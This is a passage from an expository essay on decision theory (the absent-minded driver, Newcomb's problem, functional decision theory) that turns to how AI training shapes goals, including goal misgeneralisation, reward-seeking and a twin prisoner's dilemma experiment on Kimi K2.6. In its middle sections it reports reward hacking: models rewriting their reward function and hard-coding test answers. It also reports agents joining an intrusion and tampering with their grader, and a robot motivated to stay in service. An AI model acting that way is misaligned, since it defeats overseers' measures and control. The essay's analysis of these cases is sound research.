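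This reply depends on the driver having a coin. Suppose he has none and plans always to continue. Then half of the exits he sees are first exits. Even if he holds his choice at the other exit fixed, leaving now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1. By Aumann and colleagues' own method of calculation, he should leave, but if he reasons that way at every exit, he ends up in the dangerous area with a payoff of 0. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, think that the paradox holds in full in this version, and they see no reason to assume that a driver always has a random device.

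They also question whether he should treat the other choice as fixed. If he will face identical circumstances at the next exit, a change of mind now may indicate what he will do there. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, avoids the question by modelling the driver as two agents, either of whom may come first. In the resulting game, ⅔ is the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no driver could achieve because he would have to know which agent he was.

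The disagreement resembles the one about playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells a player to hold the copy's choice fixed, no matter how similar the two are. LessWrong's *absent minded driver dilemma* describes the driver's two choices as logically correlated entirely because of his poor memory, with no outside predictor. Anyone who thinks that correlation matters against a copy should think it also matters for the driver, whose later self corresponds to the copy.

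### Whether acts inherit the merit of a disposition

The driver without a coin does best if he is disposed to keep to his plan, whatever he calculates at the exit. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended dispositions of this kind. He contrasted a *straightforward maximiser*, who always chooses the act that serves him best, with a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return.

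Suppose a population is half constrained maximisers and half straightforward maximisers, and they play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2. Constrained maximisers always recognise one another, but they mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own one time in five. A constrained maximiser then averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4 points, and a straightforward maximiser averages ½ × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2. Someone who wants a high score therefore has good reason to become a constrained maximiser, if he can.

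Yet a constrained maximiser who meets another could get 2 instead of 1 by defecting this once. Gauthier held that cooperating is still rational, because it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have.

Derek Parfit had rejected this inference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children, one after another, unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. He then begs the robber to carry out the threat, and the robber sees that threats no longer work. Taking the drug was rational, because it was the family's best chance. But the man's ravings while drugged are still irrational, even though he had reason to bring them about.

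Gauthier can reply that the drugged man isn't reasoning at all, whereas a constrained maximiser thinks about what to do and can explain it. Cases involving a clear-headed person are harder for him. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to burn down his own shop if the landlord raises the rent. He can't bluff, so the threat works only if he means it, and it has a 95% chance of working. Forming the intention may be a good gamble. But if the landlord raises the rent anyway, the shopkeeper would gain nothing by burning the shop, and it is hard to believe that he should do so because forming the intention was a good gamble.

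Gauthier later limited his view to deal with such cases. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than he would have been had he never adopted the plan. Two constrained maximisers who cooperate get 1 each, and would have got 0 as straightforward maximisers, so their cooperation is rational by this test. The shopkeeper would have been better off if he had never made the threat, so he should keep his shop. The limit gives sensible verdicts, but in adopting it Gauthier conceded Parfit's point that a disposition can be worth having even if some acts that express it are irrational.

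### The argument from wealth

Newcomb's problem raises the same issue, because the predictor responds to how people are disposed to choose. Suppose 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-boxers** | 990 get $1,000,000 | 10 get $0 | $990,000 |
| **Two-boxers** | 10 get $1,001,000 | 990 get $1,000 | $11,000 |

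According to the argument from wealth, one-boxing is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem because rationality is supposed to help people get what they want. Everyone facing the problem wants money and can foresee that one-boxers will end up with far more of it.

In *"Why Ain'cha Rich?"* (1981), David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, defended the causal theorists' reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. Nearly all the two-boxers faced an empty opaque box, so they had no chance at the million and would have got nothing if they had left the $1,000 in the other box. One-boxers win more on average only because so many more of them faced a full box, just as a hospital may have a high death rate because it admits the sickest patients.

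A one-boxer can object that patients don't become seriously ill because of how they choose a hospital, whereas the predictor filled the boxes according to how the players choose. Lewis could accept that. If someone offered him, before the prediction, a pill that would turn him into a one-boxer, he should take it according to CDT, since it would cause the predictor to fill the box. The pill would be worth up to $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 to him then, and nothing after the prediction. So both sides can agree that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box, but they disagree about whether this makes taking one box rational.

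Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) argues that it does, because philosophers should judge a theory of rational choice by how well people do when they follow it. An intuition that two-boxing is rational then carries little weight against the results. Greene's approach treats a decision theory much as Russell and Subramanian treat a program, and it also needs a probability for each environment, which their formula includes. If eccentric billionaires who reward two-boxers are common enough, CDT is more successful. Someone who judges by success must therefore say which problems count and how often they occur, which can't be determined from Newcomb's problem alone.

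### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a theory in 2017 that builds the merit of a rule into the choice of an act. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) starts from the idea that an agent's choice is the output of a mathematical function, which takes the agent's situation as its input. Other things may depend on the same function, such as a copy of the agent or the model that a predictor uses. The agent should choose the output that would be best if every one of them changed together:

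F(a) = Σ P(S if the function's output were a) · u(S)

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent computes the same function as the agent, so FDT recommends taking only one box. It recommends cooperating with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. Unlike evidential decision theory (EDT), it doesn't treat every correlation alike. A gene that causes both a disease and a taste for a harmless pleasure doesn't compute the agent's decision, so under FDT the agent may as well indulge.

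The theories differ most clearly in a story that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Parfit. A man is dying in the desert, and a passing motorist will drive him to the city only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She is very good at reading faces. Once he is in the city, paying will make him $1,000 poorer and achieve nothing he wants. Under both CDT and EDT, he should therefore not pay. If he is sure to follow either theory and she can see this in his face, she leaves him in the desert. Under FDT he pays, because her prediction depends on the same function as his choice. She therefore expects him to pay and drives him to the city.

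Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win everywhere, since a predictor could punish people for using FDT. They restrict their claim to problems where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides. This restriction is reasonable and resolves part of the difficulty that Greene's approach faces, but a mathematical problem remains. A function has only one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it had another is like asking what would happen if 7 were even. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for answering such questions.

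The philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection in a 2019 critique of FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent painfully if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, would have put a bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent can see the bomb, and nobody else is left in the universe for her choice to affect.

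Under FDT, she should take the left box. This is an excellent policy, because someone disposed to take the left box almost never finds a bomb in it, and saves $100 at a risk of death far smaller than the risk of crossing a road. But this agent has found the bomb, and if she follows the policy she burns to death to save $100. Defenders of FDT reply that hers is the one case in a trillion trillion where the policy fails, and that any good policy fails somewhere. That is a good answer if the question is which policy to program into an agent in advance. But MacAskill is asking what this agent, who can see the bomb, should do now, and how rare her situation is gives her no reason to take the left box.

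### Separating levels and separating times

The philosopher David Thorstad proposes judging a rule separately from the single choices it produces. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) begins with a woman who needs a hotel for a conference. She decides to book the first room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leads her to pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and then to book a mediocre one near the top of her price range.

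Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, would have called her booking rational, since for him behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Gauthier likewise counted an act as rational if it came from a rational disposition. Thorstad objects that this way of judging choices prevents us from saying what seems true, that she decided sensibly and made a bad booking. If somebody pointed out the better room, she would try to change the booking rather than defend it by saying that her method was sound.

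On Thorstad's view, *level separation*, we should apply the expected utility test directly to each thing we assess. A booking is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way of deciding has higher expected utility. The results can differ because the effort of searching counts against the way of deciding but not against the booking. Thorstad adds that the way of deciding often deserves at least as much attention as the choice it produces. He describes an overworked mother who borrows too much because feeding her children takes most of her attention, and who then loses her home. Whether someone thinks she deserves help may depend on whether they judge the loan or the way she divided her attention.

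Part of Thorstad's evidence that the loan was irrational is that the borrower's family could blame her for it. This is weak evidence, because they may be angry about losing their home even if she made no mistake. His argument is stronger in the hotel example, where the woman would correct her choice by her own standards.

Level separation also stops a regress. If a person should choose a good way to decide how much to save for retirement, it may seem that she should first find a good way to make that choice, and so on forever. Thorstad answers that each of these is a separate problem with its own solution, and that the solution to the higher ones will often be to do nothing, because the benefit of more thinking wouldn't justify the time and effort.

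His standard for acts can be met in any single case, unlike the similar-looking standard that Russell and Subramanian abandoned because no program could meet it. A chess player can make the best move in any particular position, even if nobody can find the best move in all of them. An engineer choosing among programs should care about the total, but someone reviewing a single game can fairly call a move a mistake. Parfit's verdict on the man who takes the drug has the same form, as does Lewis's readiness to take the pill and then both boxes. Level separation doesn't show that Lewis was right about the boxes, because it only tells us to apply a standard directly to the act, and someone who applies EDT that way will still take one box.

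In *Reasons without Persons* (2015), Brian Hedden instead judges rationality one moment at a time. He defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what a person should do at a given moment depends only on what is in her mind at that moment. Her earlier plans matter only if she now remembers them and takes them as evidence about what to do, or if she now wants to keep to them.

The driver without a coin then makes no mistake either when he plans in the bar to continue or when he decides at the exit to leave, provided that each decision fits his beliefs and wants at the time. Rationality doesn't require the two decisions to agree. He does badly, but so do two prisoners who each defect for good reasons, and we needn't conclude that either prisoner reasoned badly. If he foresees the problem while he is still in the bar, he can ask a friend to drive.

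He is comparable to two prisoners because he lacks the memory he would need to coordinate with himself, even though he wants the same thing throughout and only one man spends the night in the dangerous area. Hedden's view is harder to accept when applied to someone who remembers her plan and abandons it because of a passing temptation.

The couple who conceived a third child had firmly decided against having one. Stanovich and West argue for judging people by their own goals rather than their genes' goals, but their argument leaves open which moment's goals to use. If avoiding another child still mattered more to the couple that evening than having sex, they made a mistake by Hedden's standard as well. If desire had changed their preferences, then on his view they chose rationally that evening and could just as rationally regret it in the morning.

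## Which entity the training of an AI system optimises

The couple who conceived a third child had their own goals, even if those goals changed during the evening. It is less clear that an AI system has any. Developers train it to score highly on a measure they chose, but the system may pursue something else or nothing at all.

### How reinforcement learning works

A neural network turns an input into an output by a calculation with adjustable numbers, its *weights*. In *reinforcement learning*, the input describes a situation and the output gives a probability for each available act, so the weights determine a policy. The system acts until some end point, which completes one *run*. A program or a person gives the run a score, the *reward*, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make behaviour that scored higher more likely.

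Let θ stand for the weights, π_θ for the policy they fix, τ for a run and R(τ) for its reward. The objective is the expected reward over the policy's runs:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)], with each run τ drawn from π_θ.

The simplest rule for updating the weights, called REINFORCE, is

θ ← θ + α · R(τ) · ∇ log π_θ(τ).

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make that run more probable, and α is a small number that sets the step size.

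Suppose a cleaning robot has a single weight w and puts a piece of litter in the bin with probability 1/(1 + e^−w), which is 50% at w = 0. The robot gets a reward of 1 for binning the litter and 0 for leaving it. Let α be 0.4. If the robot bins the litter, the rule raises w by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability rises to 55%. A second success raises it to 59%. If the robot leaves the litter, the reward is 0 and w stays the same.

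Neither formula includes a term for the robot's own goals. The reward is a number supplied from outside the robot, and the arithmetic is the same whether the robot wants a clean room, wants the reward or wants nothing. The rule also doesn't identify which acts earned the reward. If the robot spins round once before binning the litter, the update makes the spin more likely too, and only averaging over many runs separates useful acts from useless ones.

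Language models instead begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Developers then use *post-training* to make them helpful, often with rewards from a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

### Five candidates for the optimised entity

"The entity that training optimises" could refer to at least five things. They differ in what shapes them, what counts as success for them and what makes the choices. Stanovich and West's principle conflates these three roles.

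| Candidate | What shapes it | What counts as success | What makes the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | each update | expected reward | nothing at this level |
| **Policy** | updates to the weights | expected reward over all runs | the running network, which applies the policy |
| **Single run** | the weights at the time | the reward for that run | the running network |
| **Character that a language model presents** | pretraining text, then post-training | whatever the character wants, if anything | the character, on one theory |
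| **Line of models** | a developer's decisions to keep, copy or withdraw them | copies in use | each copy, for its own acts |

Training shapes the weights, and through them the policy, and its measure of success is expected reward. A run gains nothing from its own score, because the run is over before the update happens. Similarly, an animal's death can change how common its genes are without benefiting the animal. The character's row is the only one in which the measure of success could belong to whatever makes the choices. A network might also acquire a goal without presenting a character, and the earlier literature focused on that possibility.

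### Learned objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what its makers or its training selected it to do, from its goal, if it has one. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but the cap does not search for ways to do this. The paper calls a system an *optimiser* only if it searches possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

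Training might produce a network that is an optimiser in this sense. The *base objective*, by which training selects among networks, could then differ from the *learned objective*, by which the network selects among plans. (Hubinger and colleagues call the second a "mesa-objective".) Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could earn full reward by looking for either doors or red things. If the doors are then painted blue and the maze contains other red objects, a network that had learned to look for red things would go to those objects instead of the doors.

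Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for inclusive fitness but produced human brains that pursue other things, as when people decide not to have children. They offer the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that selecting for one thing can produce a system that pursues another, but they don't expect it "to live up to intense scrutiny".

Training an AI system can go wrong in a way that has no counterpart in natural selection, because the base objective, which is the one used in training, may fail to capture what the programmers intend. If a robot's developer wants a clean room but rewards the robot for every item it drops in the bin, the robot can score well by emptying the bin on the floor and filling it again. That fault would be in the reward. If the robot instead learned to look for red objects because its bin was red, it would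 have a fault in what it had learned, even if the reward were perfect.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Hubinger and colleagues' argument was mainly theoretical. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In the main experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal did not match the reward.

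In another game, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless. This is the same kind of failure as overeating when a new sweetshop makes sugar plentiful.

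In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) examined an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot showed it the way. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, though it could observe them and would have done better by standing still. They also gave Gopher, a language model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values each, in which the model had to ask for those values before answering. When the next problem was 6 + 2, which had no unknown values, Gopher still generated a question about the value of 6.

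Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents or desires the goal. This is close to what Blume and Easley call the consistency view of utility, on which even a plant can maximise something. These experiments therefore show that training on one quantity can produce competent pursuit of another, but they don't establish whether anything in the network resembles human desire.

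The failure depends on the training and is sometimes easy to avoid. In the same experiments, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right learned to go for the coin. The agent continued learning in the new levels, but without any information about rewards there.

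### Whether a trained system wants reward

A system might instead learn to want the reward itself. The word "reward" encourages this idea because it suggests both a signal that changes an agent and something the agent is trying to get. In slides on reinforcement learning as a model of natural agents, de Font Reaulx (2026) presents these as two conflicting demands.

In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, defined a *reward optimiser* as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He argued that reward mainly strengthens the computations that led up to it. In his account, when a robot is rewarded for putting litter in a bin, those computations are probably about litter and bins. If the robot later works out that a button delivers its reward, it has no reason to press the button, because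 its training never strengthened any interest in doing so. A robot that cared about clean rooms would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot care about the button instead.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training doesn't have to produce systems that want reward, since evolution selected for fitness and people don't try to maximise their fitness. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies it. If the only red object in a maze is the goal, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

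The evolutionary example refutes the claim that selection for a quantity always produces a desire for it, however much evolution and training differ, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a desire. People are also a mixed example. In a footnote, Turner says he thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

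Turner's argument was about training methods that strengthen acts directly, without planning. Critics reply that such a method can still produce a network that plans, possibly to get reward. Turner later gave up one of his arguments, that an early-stage system couldn't come to value reward because it would have no concept of it. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so that later training can strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

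Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, tried to lead the model in stages to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models much more often cheat in other ways, such as by writing a program that contains the answers to its tests instead of solving the problem. Turner argues that this shows only that they find unintended ways to earn reward. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely or pursuing reward for the sake of something else.

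*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a more troubling incident from the summer of 2026. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Agents that wanted reward might behave like this, but so might agents that wanted to pass the evaluation for some other reason. Brennan and colleagues point out that these observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

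### How training differs from evolution

Natural selection changes which genes are common, and those genes help to build a brain that then learns and makes choices. Training directly changes the weights used to compute an AI system's choices, so it is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Turner also compares training to this kind of learning, using the example of how the taste of pizza strengthens the habits that led someone to the pizza shop. Because training changes the weights directly, it can correct a system as soon as its behaviour starts to lose reward, but only in situations that training includes. The CoinRun agent's weights changed many times, for example, but none of those changes taught it to turn back for a coin.

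Training also weakens the distinction between replicator and vehicle. When a developer copies a model, it copies the same weights that compute the model's choices. The copy inherits everything training did to the original, whereas the children of the couple who use contraception don't inherit their parents' decision to stop at two. Brennan and colleagues cite earlier researchers who called cultural evolution Lamarckian for the similar reason that acquired behaviour passes directly to later generations. A model therefore doesn't carry a separate set of genes that might spread to its detriment, although it can belong to a line of copies whose success differs from its own.

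Developers also have foresight, which natural selection lacks. Someone who suspects that an agent is learning to run right can scatter some coins and train it again. But it is hard to foresee which differences will matter. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees that grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. The agent's own improvement had put it in an unfamiliar situation, although nobody had changed the environment.

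### Motivations and characters

Even a developer who anticipates unusual situations sees only behaviour. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, which predicts an AI system's motivations based on which ones would lead to behaviour that training favours. For example, three robots might always bin litter during training, one because it cares about clean rooms, another because it wants reward, and the third because it wants to stay in service. They get the same scores, but they may act very differently if left alone with the reward button. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasises that nearly identical behaviour in training can have radically different results in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection might change an AI's motivations. This is a large omission when comparing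 AI systems with people, because Stanovich's account of human rationality relies on people being able to examine their own goals.

Language models raise the further question of what is doing the choosing. According to the *persona selection model*, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026, pretraining enables a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *R²A* (2026) adds that the goals and traits of the character organise what the model writes. It expresses the policy as a mixture, which for a list of distinct characters is

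P(act | context) = Σ P(character | context) × P(act | character, context).

Suppose that a model presents a careful character in 90% of conversations and a hasty one in the other 10%. The careful character always checks a customer's figures, and the hasty one never does. Someone who looked only at the policy would see a system that checks nine times in ten, and might conclude that it was inconsistent or nearly indifferent. Each character is perfectly consistent. (The formula describes behaviour, and *R²A* doesn't claim that the network contains a separate module for each step.)

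Some evidence suggests that the materials for these characters come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to four character traits. In one model, these patterns were present after 0.22% of pretraining, and post-training changed how the model expressed them without erasing them. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) detected emotional content in a network's activity equally well before and after post-training. Neither result shows that a character has goals or that it makes the model's choices.

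If the theory is right, the Assistant may not have a coherent set of values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as built from fragments of many speakers and warns that it could be a patchwork that values things nobody intended. The prompt also affects which character appears. According to *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), a character that rarely appears under the ordinary Assistant prompt may appear often when a user asks for it.

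### When copies succeed or fail together

Developers also choose among whole models, keeping some lines of copies and withdrawing others. Brennan and colleagues apply the arithmetic of shared risk to such a line. Each copy either completes its task or observes a rule that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and observing the rule in the other 20%, and only rewarded copies leave successors. Like the birds, the line grows fastest if its copies split in the same proportions, with 80% completing the task and 20% observing the rule. Each copy then succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always completed the task.

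The developer could first train the line in a *sandbox*, a closed test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether copies finish their tasks. Selection there favours copies that always finish, whatever objectives the designers gave them, because it acts only on behaviour. When these copies return to the mixed environment, they all fail the first time it rewards the rule, and the line lasts five generations on average.

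Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in a more varied version of this environment. Networks that learned to predict which action would be rewarded, and that kept training on all their past experience, came close to the division between actions that makes a line grow fastest. Networks trained with REINFORCE moved towards always choosing whichever action was rewarded more often in a given situation, which is best for a single copy but ruinous for the line. Even with all their past experience available, the REINFORCE networks' growth fell short of the best possible by a factor of about three per generation.

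The training objective J(θ) is an ordinary average over runs, so its value does not depend on whether copies fail separately or all at once. Training of this kind therefore optimises the single run, even if the developer cares more about the whole line of copies.

How far the two conflict depends on how developers treat failure. If each copy's luck were independent of the others', always completing the task would be best for the line as well. If a copy that broke the rule still left 10% of the usual number of successors, the best share of copies completing the task would rise from 80% to 89%. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that real language models behave as their model predicts. A copy would also need some reason to give up reward for its line, just as a bird would need a reason to nest on the plateau.

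### Scoring acts and scoring policies

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to measure how rational a trained system is. They judge each act separately. If Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking act a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and a° is the best act available there, then an act's *rational value loss* is

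loss = Q(s, a°) − Q(s, a).

An act is perfectly rational if its loss is zero. Qian and colleagues call this a "local and immediate" view of rationality. They measure the loss by the true values, regardless of what the system believes.

Russell and Subramanian instead score a whole program and compare it with the best program its machine can run. The absent-minded driver shows how the two approaches differ, although he doesn't strictly fit Qian and colleagues' framework, in which an agent knows its current state. Leaving at the first exit scores 4 less than the best act, and continuing at the second scores 3 less. His best plan is to continue with probability ⅔ at each exit. His expected loss is then ⅓ × 4 = 1⅓ at the first exit and ⅔ × ⅔ × 3 = 1⅓ at the second, or 2⅔ in all. This is the difference between the score of 4 that a driver with a perfect memory would get and the plan's expected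 score of 1⅓.

Both approaches rank policies for a given task in the same order, because the expected losses added up over a run equal the gap between the best possible average reward and the policy's own. They differ on what counts as perfect. The driver scores badly compared with someone who can remember the exits, but no one with the same memory as him could do better.

Qian and colleagues compare the total losses in training and deployment. They attribute part of the difference to changes in the environment and the rest to how well the learning algorithm generalises. In experiments on two simple games, changing the environment after training increased the losses. Training in more varied environments reduced them, much as scattering the coins did in CoinRun.

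Their measure and Russell and Subramanian's are both limited as tests of instrumental rationality, because someone outside the system supplies the standard. An agent that runs past the coin has a large rational value loss, but it would still have chosen well if its own goal were to reach the end of the level. Calling an agent rational merely because training gave it high-scoring habits would be a locus shift, like crediting cicadas with knowledge of prime numbers.

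### Systems without settled goals

By Stanovich and West's principle, an AI system is rational to the extent that its choices serve its own goals. A high reward shows that training succeeded by the developer's measure in the situations tested. It demonstrates the system's rationality only if the system's goals match that measure, which training on the reward doesn't guarantee.

The system may also lack goals definite enough to judge it by. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The actor learned a direction (right) as its proxy, while the critic learned a location, so it may be a mistake to ask which of these the agent really wanted. Bhui and colleagues distinguish irrationality, which is failing a standard one could have met, from *arationality*, where the standard doesn't apply. An agent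 that only follows habits acquired in training may be arational, however high its score.

Goals can also be unsettled because later training changes them. In an idealised version of Brennan and colleagues' model, a line of copies that has seen the environment reward a rule 100 times needs about 100 exposures to a sandbox before most copies break the rule. But an evaluator who checks one copy at each exposure is more likely than not to see a violation within the first 12 exposures.

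Researchers can ask a language model what its goals are, but developers also train it on its answers, so it may have learned to give answers that score well. A more informative test is to put the system in a situation where its possible goals would lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, so its behaviour did not show whether it was pursuing yellow things or lines. They then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of the trials that gave a clear result.

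## How the way reward is assigned shapes the decision theory an AI learns

The agents in CoinRun and the maze acted alone. Developers can also train an AI system on tasks where copies of it interact, so that one copy's reward depends partly on what the others do. All the copies share the same weights, so an update to one changes them all. The developer can reward each copy for its own result or give all the copies the same reward, and the two methods can teach opposite choices.

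### Sixteen runs of one model

Suppose sixteen runs of a model each decide once whether to cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Twelve runs cooperate and four defect. The developer scores each run by its average result against the other fifteen:

Cooperator: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 7/15, or about 0.47

Defector: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 24/15 = 1.6

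The average score over all sixteen runs is 0.75. One common type of training algorithm strengthens behaviour that scored above the group's average and weakens behaviour that scored below it. Each defector scored 0.85 above the average and each cooperator about 0.28 below, so the update makes the model more likely to defect. Perhaps only ten runs cooperate in the next group, but a defector still scores about 1.13 more than a cooperator. That gap is the same for every mix, so the updates push towards defection for as long as groups contain both.

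Yet the model would earn 1 point per run if all its runs cooperated, and it earns 0 if they all defect. To see how training can lower the very score it uses, let p be the probability that the model cooperates, and let a be the probability that one particular run does. That run can expect

s(a, p) = 2p − a,

because it gets 2 if its partner cooperates and pays 1 if it cooperates itself. If p stays fixed, raising a lowers the score. But the runs share their weights, so a and p are really the same number, and the score is 2p − p = p, which rises as the model cooperates more. The algorithm misses this because it compares runs that have the same p and differ only in what they happened to do. Causal decision theory (CDT) makes a similar comparison when it tells a player to hold a copy's choice fixed.

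If every run instead receives its group's average, all sixteen runs in a group get the same reward, such as 0.75. Comparing them with one another teaches the model nothing, so the developer has to compare groups. Suppose one group has 14 cooperators and another has 10, so their averages are 0.875 and 0.625. The midpoint is 0.75, so the algorithm strengthens everything the first group did by 0.125 and weakens everything the second group did by the same amount. Cooperation gains 14 × 0.125 − 10 × 0.125 = 0.5, and defection loses 0.5. The model learns to cooperate, but the signal is noisier because the two defectors in the better group get the same credit as its cooperators.

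### The experiment on Kimi K2.6

The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which researchers scored runs separately in this way. They trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, to find out whether a model that learned to defect against its copies would also come to favour CDT as a theory.

The experiment used 32 prompts structured as prisoner's dilemmas. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each choose whether to hold the standard price or slash it. The other stallholder is another instance of the same model, reading the same sheet. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game anyway. In a run from the first step of training, Kimi worked out that slashing was better whatever the other stallholder did. It then reasoned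 that an identical model would reach the same conclusion, and held its price.

In some prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. If the other payoffs were the same as above, the best policy for all the runs together would be to cooperate at random about 56% of the time, for an average of about 2.5 points. The best policy for the absent-minded driver is random too. But a single run still does better by defecting, so the training pushes towards defection in these prompts as well.

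At each step, Kimi produced sixteen runs for each prompt, and the algorithm strengthened or weakened each run by the difference between its score and its group's average. Training converged after 70 steps, or about 36,000 runs. The average reward fell during training, and one reader of the note objected that training which lowers the reward must be broken. The reply was that the final policy would earn more than the original against the same opponent. For example, against a player who cooperates 75% of the time, a policy that also cooperates 75% of the time earns 0.75, while one that always defects earns 1.5, though it earns nothing against itself.

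When the researchers asked Kimi which decision theory was correct, in 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) after training as before. Most of the answers that didn't favour CDT named functional decision theory (FDT) or a related theory, rather than evidential decision theory (EDT).

The researchers also used DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have correct answers and test understanding, and 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. On 24 of the 130 attitude questions, Kimi's answer changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it changed the other way. A split this lopsided would occur by chance about five times in a million. Only 3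 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were games in which two hunters must trust each other to catch a stag, and 3 were abstract. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the understanding questions correctly, so the change was not simply due to a loss of understanding.

However, CDT did not become Kimi's settled view. In one attitude question, the researchers told Kimi that users of the internet forum LessWrong overwhelmingly favour one box, and asked whether this makes EDT or CDT more convincing. They asked this about a thousand times before training and again afterwards, and the share of answers for CDT rose from 11.8% to 25.4%.

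### What else could explain the change

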